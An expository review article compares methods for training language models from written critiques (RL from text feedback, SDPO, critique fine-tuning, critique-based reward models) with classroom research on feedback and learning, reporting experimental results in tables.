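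Preference labels did better than either. The researchers trained a reward model on them and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, and the chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model. The comparison is uneven because this method generates 64 summaries for each one it delivers. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the critique-trained model, the win rate rose to 50.8%, so the labels and the critiques apparently provided partly different information.

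Judges preferred revisions to the original summaries 63.9% of the time when the model had a human critique, and 59.4% of the time when it was only told to improve the summary. About two-thirds of the improvement over an even 50% therefore needed no critique. Even with a critique, revisions fixed the critique's main point only half the time. Smaller models were much worse at using feedback. On a simple test that asked models to remove certain words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next size down, with 6.7 billion, succeeded 8.2% of the time.

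### From the second attempt to the first

By 2026, models with 8 billion weights could revise their work well enough for researchers to combine critiques with RL. Song and colleagues call their version RL from Text Feedback. One round goes like this:

1. The model gets a question and writes a first attempt, which receives a score.
2. A critic writes a critique of that attempt.
3. The model gets the question, its first attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt, which also receives a score.
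4. Training adjusts the weights.

Ordinary multi-turn RL, the obvious choice for the last step, tries to raise the total score of both attempts. This makes the model better at following corrections, but its first attempts tend to improve only as much as their own scores allow. The second score makes a good second attempt more likely after the question, the first attempt and the critique. Someone who asks a chatbot a question hasn't supplied a critique, so this skill doesn't improve the first answer.

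Song and colleagues' first method is the self-distillation described earlier, which trains the model to write the second attempt from the question alone. It weights each second attempt by its score minus the average score of the first attempts.

Suppose the model fails the ticket problem four times, gets a critique of each attempt, and then succeeds on all four second attempts. The model learns nothing from ordinary RL on the first attempts, because all four scores are 0, or from comparing the second attempts with one another, because all four scores are 1. Comparing the second attempts with the first gives each second attempt a weight of +1. This weight shrinks as first attempts improve and reaches zero once the model no longer needs the critique.

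Strictly, each update should also correct for the fact that the model saw a critique when it wrote the revision. The correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1/28,500. Ratios this extreme made training unstable, and Song and colleagues got better results without the correction.

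Their second method keeps ordinary multi-turn RL and adds a loss for predicting the critique. This helps most when successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, RL needs on the order of a thousand attempts to get a reliable update direction, but every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict.

The table shows how well the trained models did on their first attempt, with no critique available. RL here means GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the standard method. The writing scores are on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rest are percentages.

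| Task | Before training | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts | Trained on second attempt | Trained to predict critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (route puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, first training set | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
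| MATH500, second training set | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, first training set | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, second training set | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On two of the three puzzles, adding critiques to ordinary RL did not improve first attempts, while both new methods more than doubled the score. But on the third, Binary Matrix, ordinary RL with two attempts reached 95%, perhaps because both attempts use the same weights, so a solution the model finds on the second can carry over to the first. The gains in maths were smaller, at 2 to 8 points on MATH500. AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of 3 points there is less than one question.

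Classroom research suggested that critiques should have their largest lead on problems unlike those in training. These results suggest the opposite. Song and colleagues note that the largest gains came on the puzzles and LitBench, where test problems closely resembled the training problems. The same model took both writing tests after training only on stories. Training on second attempts put it 2.0 marks ahead of one-attempt RL on stories, but only 0.8 ahead on varied writing. Marks on two different tests aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the lead grows as problems become less like those in training.

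The researchers also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, which is close to the classroom comparison of explanations and verdicts. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the model trained on its second attempts did better with full critiques.

This is good evidence that the words matter, but the critic was Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times as large as the Llama model it was helping. A critic that strong can often solve the problem itself, and its critiques may give away parts of the solution. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained to imitate the critic's own answers, so it can't separate the benefit of criticism from the benefit of getting help from a stronger model.

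### Credit for each word

Training on a second attempt gives every token in it the same weight. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead identifies which tokens in the first attempt were wrong. A "student" model answers the question. The "teacher", which is the same model with feedback added to its prompt, then computes how probable each token of the student's answer is given that feedback, without writing a new answer.

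GRPO gives attempt i a single value, usually called its advantage, by comparing it with a group of attempts at the same question:

A(i) = score of attempt i − average score of the group

Every token in the attempt gets this value. A common variant, which Cui, Li and Li (2026) set out in *A Brief Overview*, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With one success in four, that turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58, but every token in an attempt still gets the same number. SDPO computes a separate value for each token:

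A(i, token) = log [probability with feedback / probability without feedback]

Both probabilities take the earlier tokens of the attempt as given. Suppose the model writes the wrong ticket answer and the feedback is "the 25% comes off £44". With invented probabilities, and one success in the group of four, the values would be:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
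| "44" in "the new price is £44" | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| "40" in "25% of 40 is 10" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| "44" in the same place, which the model didn't write | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 | None |
| "10" in "25% of 40 is 10" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.25 |

SDPO barely changes the correct first step and applies nearly all of the penalty to "40". It also raises the probability of "44", a candidate token that the model didn't output. It doesn't penalize "10", since 25% of 40 is 10.

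The full loss adds up, over all positions in the answer, the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL = sum of p × log(p / q)

In this formula, p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. At the position of the mistake, if all the other tokens together have a probability of 0.10 without feedback and 0.05 with it, the sum is about 1.62. The sum is zero where the student and teacher agree. Training adjusts only the student's probabilities, because otherwise the loss could also fall if the teacher learned to ignore the feedback. The teacher's weights either follow the student's slowly or stay close to their original values. When Hübotter and colleagues removed this limit on the teacher's weights, training eventually broke down.

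In one real example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. The feedback was "Don't include n." The probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range, even though the feedback didn't include a corrected program.

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of contest questions. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

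The model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. During training, its programs ran against half of each problem's checks, and the final score used all of them. The result therefore shows faster learning on these problems but doesn't measure transfer to new ones.

The feedback was also a mixture. If one of the model's other attempts at a problem had succeeded, the teacher got that solution. If none had, it got the error message or failed check. In shorter runs, the researchers tested each kind of feedback separately. The model reached 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error output alone did about as well as GRPO had with plain scores. In classroom terms, most of SDPO's lead came from combining correct-answer feedback with a rough kind of explanation.

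Token-by-token credit and the extra information in the feedback both contributed to SDPO's lead over GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's values over each answer, so that every token in it got the same number, accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. Fine-tuning on the model's revised answers, the older approach used by Scheurer and colleagues, reached 42.7% in the same setting.

A method can get better results by using the same information differently. In a separate set of experiments on science questions and using software tools, the only feedback was a right-or-wrong score. SDPO and GRPO had the same attempts and scores to work with, but SDPO showed the teacher a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO averaged about 70%, compared with 67% for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher on biology with both models. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on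 average.

Error messages are most useful on problems the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues tested problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. With SDPO, the model learned from error messages before its first success and needed about a third as many attempts as repeated guessing to reach the same chance of solving them.

Weaker models benefited less. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The teacher's probabilities are better than the student's only if the model understands the feedback. Hattie and Timperley reported a similar limit in pupils.

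### Learning to write the critique

Song and colleagues used critique prediction alongside RL, but Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had already tried it alone in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, with answers from the web, about half of which were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and they trained a model to produce that critique from the question and answer. The model got better at answering questions even though it never trained on answering them.

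For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate the web answers, only those that GPT-4o had judged correct, or GPT-4o's own answers. Each set had 50,000 examples. The scores are average percentages across six maths tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Web answers | Checked web answers | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
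| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of demonstrations by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because the same strong helper wrote both the solutions and the critiques, so its knowledge alone can't explain why training on the critiques worked better. Length alone can't explain it either, since a set of shorter critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math to 55.2%.

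Bad answers also proved useful in the experiment. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the unchecked web answers cut its score almost in half, but training it to criticise answers from the same source raised its score by 11 points. Pupils, by contrast, had learned less when some of their worked examples were incorrect.

The comparison with scores is closer. An open copy of DeepSeek's recipe trained the same Qwen2.5-Math model with RL. The model averaged 48.9% on five tests with RL alone and 50.9% when it first imitated another model's solutions. Critique fine-tuning averaged 50.2%. The critique run took 8 GPU-hours and each RL run took 1,152, but the 8 hours leave out the computing GPT-4o needed to write 50,000 critiques. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the model averaged 52.0% on six tests, about 5 points lower than with GPT-4o's critiques but still above its score when it imitated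 GPT-4o's answers.

### Human critiques for reward models

People's comments can also affect a model indirectly, by improving the reward model that scores it. Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before they name the better one. Developers usually train them with RL that rewards only the final choice, but with only two options, a reward model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared several models' critiques with human ones. Among cases where the model picked the right answer, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for one smaller model.

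Their remedy was to reward good reasons as well as right choices. A wrong choice earned 0 points. A right choice earned 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 more if the critique's main arguments overlapped enough with those of a human critic. Another model, GPT-5 mini, measured the overlap, using human critiques from the public dataset HelpSteer3. Most of the 164,000 training pairs had only a label, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for those.

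They report that the bonus raised the average score of a reward model with 7 billion weights from 61.6% to 64.8% over seven tests. But the seven scores in their table average 63.4%, which makes the gain about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. In the critiques, words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer, and "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common. AI judges also compared two chatbots, one trained using each reward model. They preferred the answers from the chatbot whose reward model had the bonus 52.3% of the time and the other chatbot's answers 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties.

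Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single bonus throws away most of what a human critique contains. They turn it into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. A second model learns to write such checklists for pairs without a human critique, and a third marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the three counts, the bonus is proportional to

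2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that makes two points correctly, leaves out one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. If the reward model chooses the wrong answer in every attempt at a pair, it tries again with the marked checklist but no label showing which answer is better. A successful retry becomes training material, much as in Song and colleagues' method.

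This method used 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 pairs that had only labels. Compared with RL on the final choice, it raised average accuracy on seven tests from 65.9% to 69.2% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 67.4% to 70.3% for one with 12 billion. Li and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' simpler bonus on the same data, and it changed the averages by only +0.3 and −0.2 points. Human critiques may therefore add little when training reduces them to one number.

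Fine-tuning the smaller model to imitate the human critiques wasn't enough either. It lowered the model's average from 62.9% to 61.4%, although it used only the 12,000 pairs that had critiques. The checklists worked better, but a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had written them from the human comments, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. Performance kept rising as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 while keeping the total number of pairs fixed.

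### How much do these results say about human comments?

The largest gains came without human critics. A larger model wrote the critiques for Song and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote them for *Critique Fine-Tuning*, and SDPO used program output and the model's own solutions. These experiments support the classroom prediction that learners gain more from explanations than from scores, at least when the critic is reliable and the learner can understand the critique. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would learn from the comments of ordinary users or paid annotators.

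Annotators' critiques are harder to use than researchers' own, at least for picking good revisions. In 2022, when Scheurer and colleagues wrote the critiques themselves, a program could pick good revisions by choosing the ones closest in meaning to the critique. A year later, with annotators' more varied critiques, the same program did no better than choosing at random. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that this difference also explains why 100 critiques had seemed to be enough in 2022.

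*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing AI and human feedback given to a total of 4,813 students. Most of the studies were on language and writing. In those that tested students only after the feedback, AI feedback had an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). In those that tested students before and after, AI feedback led to 0.36 standard deviations more improvement (−0.37 to 1.1). Both intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that either kind of feedback is better, and the intervals are too wide to show that the two work equally well.

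The studies also disagreed strongly with one another. For improvement between tests, AI feedback came out 0.72 ahead of teachers' feedback and 0.82 behind classmates', but again neither figure was clearly different from zero. Kaliisa and colleagues describe the 0.72 as an advantage for teachers, but by their own definition a positive number favours AI. The search for studies ended in January 2024, and only five of the 41 papers tested generative AI of the kind that now writes critiques for training. Twenty tested rule-based programs, which mainly correct grammar and sentences.

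## Why do critiques sometimes fail to produce lasting learning?

Hübotter and colleagues tested their model on the problems it had trained on, so they couldn't tell whether it had got better at programming in general. Teachers face the same uncertainty whenever a pupil does well with help available.

### Practice scores and later scores

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Feedback in Computer-Based Instruction* (Azevedo and Bernard, 1995) combined studies of feedback from teaching software. Feedback had an average effect size of 0.80 in 22 studies that tested students straight after the lesson, but 0.35 in nine studies with a delayed test. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Still, anyone who looked only at the immediate tests would have overestimated the later benefit by more than a factor of two.

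Research on physical skills suggests that critiques can fail because learners come to rely on them. *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, 1984) reviewed experiments in which people practised a movement and found out after their attempts how far off they had been. Frequent feedback tended to improve performance during practice, but often led to worse performance later, when the feedback stopped. The paper's guidance hypothesis is that feedback steers learners to the right movement so well that they rely on it instead of learning to detect their own errors.

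Bastani and colleagues found something similar with chatbots in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with one of two GPT-4 tutors, or with only their books and notes, and then took an exam without any help. One tutor, GPT Base, worked like an ordinary chatbot. The researchers gave the other, GPT Tutor, the solution to each problem, common mistakes and teachers' advice on hints, and instructed it not to give the answer away.

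| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than pupils who practised without a chatbot. Many pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer. GPT Base was also wrong about half the time, so the two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed.

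### The coding test with new problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a test closer to that exam. They repeated the coding experiment with SDPO, which moves each token of a model's answer towards what the same model would have written with feedback in view. This time they trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. They ran SDPO and GRPO, which learns only from scores, four times each on three models.

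The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved. The last column is for problems the model had trained on, but with checks it hadn't seen.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, old problems with new checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The large gains in the last column show that SDPO had learned to solve the old problems, rather than just fitting its programs to the checks it had seen. But this didn't help it solve new problems.

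The experiment also reproduced the original finding. After 80 training steps, about as long as the original comparison lasted, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the old problems with all three models. GRPO kept improving and overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, but SDPO stayed ahead on Olmo.

If the two sets split the original 131 problems evenly, each has about 65, so one problem is worth about 1.5 points. SDPO's losses on the Qwen models are then less than two problems each, and it may simply have taught them nothing general. Olmo's loss is much too large to dismiss this way. GRPO's gains are also small, roughly two to three problems, but it did better than SDPO on every model.

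### Gains in one subject, losses in others

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. Here the feedback was a different attempt at the same question that had succeeded, so the results concern correct solutions more than critiques. The first two score columns show percentages on the training subject. The last two show the average change, in points, on the other four subjects.

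| Trained on | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Averaged over the five subjects, the two methods taught the subject itself about equally well. But after SDPO training on any of the sciences, the model did worse elsewhere. Training on physics cut its average score on software tool use from 57.9% to 12.5%, although the four runs differed a lot. Training on tool use was the exception, but SDPO didn't teach that subject successfully, and the model's score on it fell from 57.9% to 53.5%.

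So SDPO's lead disappeared on unfamiliar problems, where classroom research had predicted it would be largest.

### Why the feedback pointed the wrong way

SDPO's teacher is the copy of the model that is given the feedback. Ideally, it would make all the right answers the model might give more likely, using the same formula as the ideal model in direct preference optimisation, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time and β, the penalty for drifting, is 1. The ideal teacher multiplies the probability of every right answer by 2.72 before rescaling, so it is right about 48% of the time. Every right answer gains by the same factor, so a model that can use three good methods keeps all three. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, imitating this teacher would move the weights in the same direction as RL.

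A copy of the model that has just read one correct program may favour it over equally good alternatives, and a model that imitates this copy then writes less varied programs. Models did write fewer distinct solutions to each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's weight updates with the direction that would most improve performance on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If it is positive, a small enough step improves the expected score on new problems. For Qwen3-8B, it was +0.12 with GRPO and −0.17 with SDPO. SDPO's direction hardly varied from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. SDPO therefore provided the steady signal its designers wanted, but the signal consistently pointed away from better performance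 on new problems.

This measurement covers only the start of training, so it can't fully explain the results. On Olmo, SDPO's direction was slightly favourable (+0.06), yet that model lost the most on new problems.

A second set of experiments tested whether the feedback mattered at all. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO, shows the teacher copy a reference solution to a maths problem. In its original form, the teacher copy also runs in "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the model in training answers directly. Adhinarta and colleagues removed the solution or swapped it for the solution to a different problem. Qwen3-8B had averaged 19.3% on three maths competitions before training. Afterwards, answering directly, it averaged:

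| What the teacher copy saw | Teacher copy in thinking mode | Teacher copy answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Training with a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as training with a solution to the right one, and training with no solution worked better than both. Using the wrong problem's solution is like giving pupils comments on somebody else's essay. The improvement came from teaching the model to think before it answered. Adhinarta and colleagues list three other groups who reached the same conclusion about OPSD around the same time.

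These findings don't apply to every way of learning from critiques. Adhinarta and colleagues studied SDPO and OPSD on their own and left out methods that combine a teacher copy with ordinary RL. Song and colleagues used scores throughout as well as critiques, and their models gained several points on maths from the critiques.

### Training away doubt

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how a model writes when it has been shown the answer. The study used 100 maths problems that a reasoning model with 7 billion weights sometimes solved. Without a solution in view, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" 182 times. With a full solution in view, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times. Its success rate rose from 30%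 to 98%.

The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written alone | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Both sets contained only correct answers, but the confident ones did great damage. In the ticket problem, a model working alone might write "Wait, is that 25% of £40 or of £44?" and correct its mistake. A copy that has been given the critique doesn't need to check, so a model trained to imitate it learns to skip the check even when it is unsure of the answer.

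To test whether losing these words causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised ten of them during GRPO. The model's answers got shorter and its scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of shorter answers, which gave the model less room to work things out.

The number of training problems also mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 128 problems or fewer, the model quickly did well on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. But it got worse on competition problems it hadn't seen, and the decline was larger when it had trained on fewer problems. GRPO's results improved as the number of problems grew. SDPO's earlier success in chemistry fits this pattern, because a model can safely stop expressing doubt on problems it has practised many times,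 and Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came in only six main types.

Feedback also has a different effect on a right answer than on a wrong one. After a wrong answer, a disagreement between the model and its teacher copy may be a correction. After a right answer, it pushes the model to abandon a method that worked. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, therefore reversed the signal on correct attempts. They used GRPO but gave each token of a correct attempt extra or reduced credit according to the ratio

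(probability without the solution) / (probability with the solution)

If the model gives "consider" a probability of 0.3 on its own and 0.1 when it can see a solution, the ratio is 3, and the token gets extra credit, up to a cap. Tokens with high ratios, such as "wait" and "another", tended to open a new line of thought, while those with low ratios, such as "conclude" and "final", tended to close one. On AIME 2024, an 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 19.8% after plain GRPO, 17.3% with a method that favours the teacher copy's choices, and 27.9% with the reversed signal.

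### When a failure report explains too little

Some feedback fails because the learner can't tell from it what to change. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs in a small special-purpose language to check whether a string of coloured symbols contains a given pattern. The model solved 0.4% of the test problems before training and only 1.0% after SDPO. It had one attempt at each problem, so the teacher copy usually received a report of what had failed but no successful attempt.

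Zhang and colleagues then had the model write an explanation of each failure and keep a running list of lessons, which the teacher copy could consult on later problems. In one case, the model had to write a program that accepted any string containing BRBR, where B is blue and R is red. Its program rejected GBRBR. The failure report showed that this was wrong, and the model explained that the program had stopped at the leading G instead of searching further. It added a rule to skip symbols outside the pattern. The next version skipped too much and went into an endless loop when it ran out of symbols, so the model added a second rule, and the version after that passed every check.

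With these explanations and lessons, the model solved 35.8% of the test problems, none of which had appeared in training. On a more lenient measure, the share of checks passed, it scored 77%. That fell to 61% without the list of lessons and 51% without the explanations of individual failures, so the explanations seem to have mattered most.

Nobody gave the model outside advice. Its program and the failure report already contained the information it needed, but someone or something had to connect the two.

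The method's success varied across tasks. It reached only 7% on a harder simulation of bouncing objects. It reached 53.7% on labeling financial terms, but a version of SDPO that also learned from the model's own successes reached 50.3% without any explanations. On an easier simulation, performance declined late in training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough.

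Even so, the result shows that self-distillation can improve performance on new problems, at least when they resemble the old ones, so the failure that Adhinarta and colleagues found isn't inevitable.

### Learners who can't use the critique

A model can't learn from an explanation it can't follow. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Performance soon fell to almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the teacher copy couldn't understand the feedback in its prompt and so gave the model nonsense to imitate.

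Their remedy is to train the teacher copy too. The model first learns, while it can see the feedback, to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. It then learns to answer without the feedback as this improved teacher copy would. On science questions, a model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 74.3% with this method, compared with 69.8% for GRPO and 66.3% for SDPO. But for base models and for maths, the extra training only delayed the collapse, and GRPO remained the best method.

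Sometimes a model does better with help but doesn't retain the improvement when the help is removed. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It often did better when its prompt included a successful attempt at the same question, but its unaided performance didn't reliably catch up. For much of the training it got almost nothing right, and it fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that hardly depended on the question.

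Yang and colleagues suggest that a successful attempt makes the teacher copy behave as if it had already found the evidence, which the unaided model still has to look for. Another part of the problem was that the teacher copy changed whenever the model did. When its weights followed the model's slowly, the average score rose from 11.4% before training to 20.6%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO. But in maths experiments by Kim, Luo and colleagues, the same update rate did worse than leaving the teacher copy unchanged.

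Weak models at first seem to respond to explanations in the opposite way to weak pupils. In *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, only explanations clearly helped novices, while learners who already knew a lot benefited from every kind of feedback except hints and similar guidance. The weakest models benefit less from explanations than stronger models do.

But these learners are weak at different things. A pupil who knows little about percentages can still read the sentence "the 25% comes off £44", while a base model may lack the equivalent of reading comprehension. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained is a better match for the novice pupil, because it could follow explanations well but hardly ever solved a problem in the unfamiliar programming language. It gained very little from failure reports and a great deal from explanations, as the classroom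 finding predicts. A learner's knowledge of the subject and its ability to use feedback therefore need to be measured separately.

### What a useful critique contains

The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989) that, to improve, learners need to know what good work looks like, compare their own work with it, and do something to close the gap. A critique that only reports a failure may help with the comparison, but it leaves the learner to work out how to close the gap.

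Borges and colleagues turned ideas like Sadler's into a framework for language models called FELT, short for feedback, errors, learner and task. It sorts the content of feedback into four types, which for the ticket problem might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Learner status: what the learner got right or wrong | "£44 is right, but £10 isn't" |
| Goal: the correct answer or a model solution | "The passenger pays £33" |
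| Procedural: what to do on the next attempt | "Take a quarter of £44 and subtract it" |
| Peripheral: background on the task or its concepts | "A railcard discount applies to the current fare" |

Ten further dimensions describe how to present this content, including how detailed it is, how much of the answer it covers and whether the learner can act on its instructions. Borges and colleagues expect all ten to affect how models respond, but had not tested this. The framework still helps describe experiments. For example, the coding feedback in the SDPO experiments included learner status (failed checks) and a goal (a successful program), but usually no procedural content.

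In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a critique useful by scoring each one on the revisions it produced. A model revised its answer five times with the same critique, and a language-model judge compared each revision with the original twice, once in each order. The critique's score was the average of these ten comparisons, counting a win for the revision as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The researchers trained some critics to achieve high scores. For comparison, they trained others to write critiques that a judge preferred without seeing any revisions.

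People then compared the results for 200 answers. The critic trained on revisions had 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Compared with | Lead when people judged the critiques | Lead when people judged the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same critic without training | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| The critic trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
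| An untrained critic with 70 billion weights | 50.5 | 19.5 |

People liked the critiques from the critic trained on preferences almost as much as those from the critic trained on revisions. But its critiques led to worse revisions, which were about as far behind as those made with the other critics. According to Yu and colleagues, these critiques analysed mistakes thoroughly but tended to give vague suggestions, and some criticised the wrong thing. On a test of competition maths, 17% of the original answers were right. After revision, 25% were right with the untrained critic, 22% with the critic trained on preferences and 32% with the one trained on revisions.

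Developers who ask people to rate critiques could therefore reward critiques that read well instead of ones that give useful advice. The revision score has its own weakness, because the model revises while it can still see the critique. In Bastani's terms, that makes it a practice score. A critique that gives away the answer would score very well, regardless of what the model could later do without help.

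### Do pupils and models fail for the same reason?

Pupils and models both look better when a test resembles practice, but often for different reasons. Azevedo and Bernard found a drop on delayed tests, which may be partly due to forgetting. A model's weights don't change between training and testing, so it forgets only if developers train it on something else.

Reliance on help also works differently for models than for pupils. Bastani's pupils could ask for the answer and skip the work. In SDPO, the model can't do this because it always writes its attempt before the teacher copy receives feedback. Ordinary RL with two attempts comes closer to the classroom failure, because it did little to improve the first attempt on several of Song and colleagues' tasks.

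The loss of doubt looks very much like the effect the guidance hypothesis describes, since both a person who practises a movement with feedback and the model end up worse at catching their own errors. But the person never learns to catch errors because the feedback identifies them, whereas the model could already catch them and training removed the habit by making words such as "wait" less likely. Practising with feedback doesn't directly punish people for noticing that something feels wrong.

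The clearest cause shared by pupils and models is feedback that the learner can't connect to the mistake. Explanations help pupils more reliably than hints do, and they helped Zhang and colleagues' model far more than raw failure reports did. In both cases the learner has to know which step to change and why.

In studies of movement, learners who get feedback on fewer attempts can do better later. Developers could test how far this guidance hypothesis applies to models by giving critiques on a random half of a model's attempts, or only on the failed ones. Both versions should help if constant guidance is the problem, but critiquing only failed attempts should help much more than critiquing a random half if the damage comes from overwriting reasoning that already worked.

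## What does research on tutoring predict about correcting a model step by step?

Feedback also differs in how closely it follows the work. A tutor can respond to each line of a pupil's working, while marked homework often comes back with one tick or cross per problem. Research on tutoring has compared the two, but its best-known estimate is far too high and measures something broader than this difference.

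### Bloom's two standard deviations

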